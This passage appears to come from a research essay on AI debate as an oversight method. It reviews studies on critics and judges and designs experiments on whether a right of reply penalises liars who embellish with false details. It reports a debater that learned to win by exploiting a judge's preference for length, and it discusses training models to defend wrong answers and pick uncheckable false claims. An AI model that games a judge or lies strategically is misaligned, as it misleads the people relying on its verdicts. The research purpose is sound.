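The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. With a critic present, judges in the three successful pairs had done their own checking in at least 91% of them. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked less when there was a critic. The rate fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it.

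A judge like this would do little to deter embellishment, because it would treat a correct refutation as just one more opinion to report. But Elasky and colleagues compared only five pairs, and the successful ones also used more capable models, so checking may not explain their success.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, leaving out the later speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts. One reply may therefore be enough to expose a false detail, at least when the judge can see the whole problem, as these judges could.

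None of these three studies trained debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one system to solve mathematics problems and to argue, as a critic, that the solution is wrong. A weaker model judged the debates. The system's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a system trained to satisfy the same judge without a critic.

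In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic came to write much longer statements and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for length, and they prevented it by limiting critics to 150 words. A debater can therefore learn in training to exploit such a preference without being told to. But the researchers did not vary the number of false claims, so their results do not show whether false details helped the critic.

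### Separating the penalty from other effects

The missing experiment would vary whether the liar adds false details and whether the opponent may answer them. It could use stories that the debaters can quote from but the judge cannot read, as in the experiments with checked quotations. The liar would defend an assigned wrong answer with either a plain account, containing only the claims the answer needs, or an embellished account that adds five false details.

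The honest debater would then give a speech of fixed length. In half the debates, it would write the speech after reading the liar's account, so it could respond to the added details. In the other half, it would write the speech knowing only which answer the liar would defend.

This gives four groups of debates. The plain accounts are necessary because a reply helps the honest debater against them too. Without them, the experimenters might mistake this general benefit for a penalty on detail. The main measure is how far the right to answer changes the effect of embellishment:

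change = (*E*₁ − *P*₁) − (*E*₀ − *P*₀).

*E* and *P* are the liar's win rates with embellished and plain accounts. The subscript is 1 if the opponent can answer and 0 if it cannot. A negative result means that letting the opponent answer makes embellishment less useful to the liar.

Embellished accounts are naturally longer, so the experimenters should pad the plain ones with restatements of the same claims. Otherwise, a judge's preference for length could look like an effect of detail. Every story should appear in all four groups, with each side speaking first half the time, and each judge should see only one debate. The experimenters should keep debates in which the embellishment fails to persuade anyone.

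The table shows what the results might look like under the earlier model, with five independent details worth four points each. It compares an opponent who can refute each detail 10% of the time with one who can refute each 2% of the time. For simplicity, it assumes that a reply makes no difference to plain accounts.

| | No reply | Reply, 10% chance of refuting each detail | Reply, 2% chance of refuting each detail |
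|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's win rate, plain account | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Liar's win rate, embellished account | 70% | 41% | 63% |
| Effect of embellishment | +20 points | −9 points | +13 points |
| Change due to the right to answer | | −29 points | −7 points |

Letting the opponent answer hurts the embellishing liar in both cases, but at 2% the liar still does better by embellishing. The experimenters therefore also need to report *E*₁ − *P*₁, the effect of embellishment when the opponent can answer.

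### How many verdicts the experiment needs

If each group has *n* independent verdicts and the liar's true win rate is *p*, the variance of the measured win rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The main measure combines four win rates, so its variance is about four times as large. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

√(4*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For a change of size *d*, this requires

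*n* = 2.8² × 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

With a win rate of about 40% and a change of 10 points, *n* is 7.84 × 0.96/0.01, or roughly 750 verdicts per group and about 3,000 across the four groups. Detecting a simple 10-point difference between two groups would take only about 375 verdicts in each.

Smaller changes take many more verdicts to detect. A five-point change would need about 3,000 per group. In the table's two examples, the seven-point change would need about 1,600 per group and the 29-point change about 90. An experiment with 369 judges, as many as Liu and colleagues had, would have about 92 in each group and could reliably detect only changes of 29 points or more.

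Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 20 people in each of ten groups to detect a medium effect, *f* = 0.25, where *f* compares the differences due to the experiment with the ordinary variation between people. A 10-point change in the proposed experiment corresponds to an *f* of only about 0.05. For a given design, the required sample grows with the inverse square of *f*, so detecting an effect one-fifth the size takes a sample about 25 times as large.

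The figure of 750 also depends on verdicts being independent, but people who judge the same debate tend to agree. If ten people judge each debate and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.05, the sample has to be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, or about 1,090 per group. Repeated verdicts from one AI model on one transcript are even less independent. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per debate to reduce noise in the training signal, but those samples would not count as eight independent verdicts here.

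Adding more judges cannot make up for having too few stories. Suppose the effect of the right to answer varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 10 points. However many people judged the stories, the standard error of the estimated average effect across stories in general would be at least five points with four stories and at least one point with 100.

### Adding true accounts and harder conditions

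A debate format that makes every added detail risky would hurt honest debaters too. The experimenters should therefore run a second set of debates, varying whether the honest debater embellishes the account with true but unnecessary details and whether the liar answers it. The liar could still cast doubt on true details, and a judge who cannot read the story might believe the liar.

This second set needs another 3,000 verdicts. The experimenters could then compare how embellishment affects honest and dishonest debaters when the opponent can answer. That comparison also combines four win rates, so 750 verdicts per group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

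The first version of the experiment should be easy for the honest debater. A single sentence in the story would contradict each false detail, and the judge would have plenty of time. Later versions could change one condition at a time:

- Checkability: remove the contradicting sentences from the text that the debaters can quote. The details would still be false according to the full story, but nobody in the debate could prove it.
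- Judge time: cut the time for reading and deciding from 15 minutes to three.
- Cost of refutation: use details that the opponent can disprove only by combining four passages from different parts of the story.

Testing the easy version and these three variations would require about 12,000 verdicts for false accounts alone, and testing every combination would require 24,000. AI judges could help identify which conditions matter most, but the experimenters would have to confirm the results with people, because Carro and colleagues found that debate can help human judges while leaving some AI judges worse off.

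The experimenters should also record which false details the opponent disputes and which ones the judge considers refuted. If opponents seldom dispute false details, the penalty fails because the judge seldom sees those details challenged. If judges accept most refutations and still choose the dishonest debater's answer, the problem is how they weigh refuted details.

### Results for and against the argument

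If the argument is right, a liar with an embellished account will win less often than one with a plain account when the opponent can answer. Most of the difference should come from the opponent's being able to answer, and true embellishments should lower an honest debater's win rate much less. With 750 verdicts per group, the margin of error for *E*₁ − *P*₁ is about five points, so a nine-point drop like the one in the table would be clear evidence of a penalty.

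If the liar still gained from embellishing in the easy version, that would count against the argument. A format that cannot penalise false details when one sentence refutes them is unlikely to do so when refutation is harder. An effect close to zero would be a milder failure, since the right to answer would have removed the benefit of embellishing without giving the liar a reason to stop. If the format penalised true and false embellishments equally, it would be penalising detail in general, which a word limit could do more simply.

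A penalty for embellishment might also appear when the added details can be checked and disappear when they can't. That result would fit the argument as long as its supporters claim only that debate deters checkable lies.

### A liar that chooses its own details

Scripted accounts allow a fair comparison because the experimenters randomly choose which debates contain false details. But the experimenters also choose the details, and a liar trying to win would choose more carefully. In the earlier model, safer details helped the liar even though random details hurt it. A format could therefore penalise scripted details heavily and still reward a liar that has learned which details opponents fail to refute.

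To test this, experimenters could train some liars against opponents who can reply and others against opponents who cannot. The honest debaters should train as well, so that the liars don't learn to rely on a weak opponent. If the argument is right, the liars who face replies will learn to use fewer false details than the others. If they use just as many but switch to ones that nobody can check, the format will have changed how they lie without making them more honest.

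The training would have to assign the dishonest debater the wrong answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues found that training improved accuracy even when they had prompted the system to misbehave, so a system that could choose its answer might stop defending false ones. That would be a good result for debate, but this test needs a debater who is skilled at defending false answers. Both sides would also need the same word limit, and it would have to be long enough for the dishonest debater to embellish.

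To test whether embellishment helps a trained liar, experimenters could remove the unnecessary details from a random half of its accounts before the opponent sees them, replacing the missing words with restatements. Simply comparing its longer accounts with its shorter ones would not answer the question, because the liar might embellish most when its case is weak. People who had no part in the training would judge the debates. If the liar won more often with its details left in, even though the opponent could answer them, it would have learned to embellish in ways that help it win. The experimenters should repeat the training several times, since a single run might produce an unusually good or bad liar.
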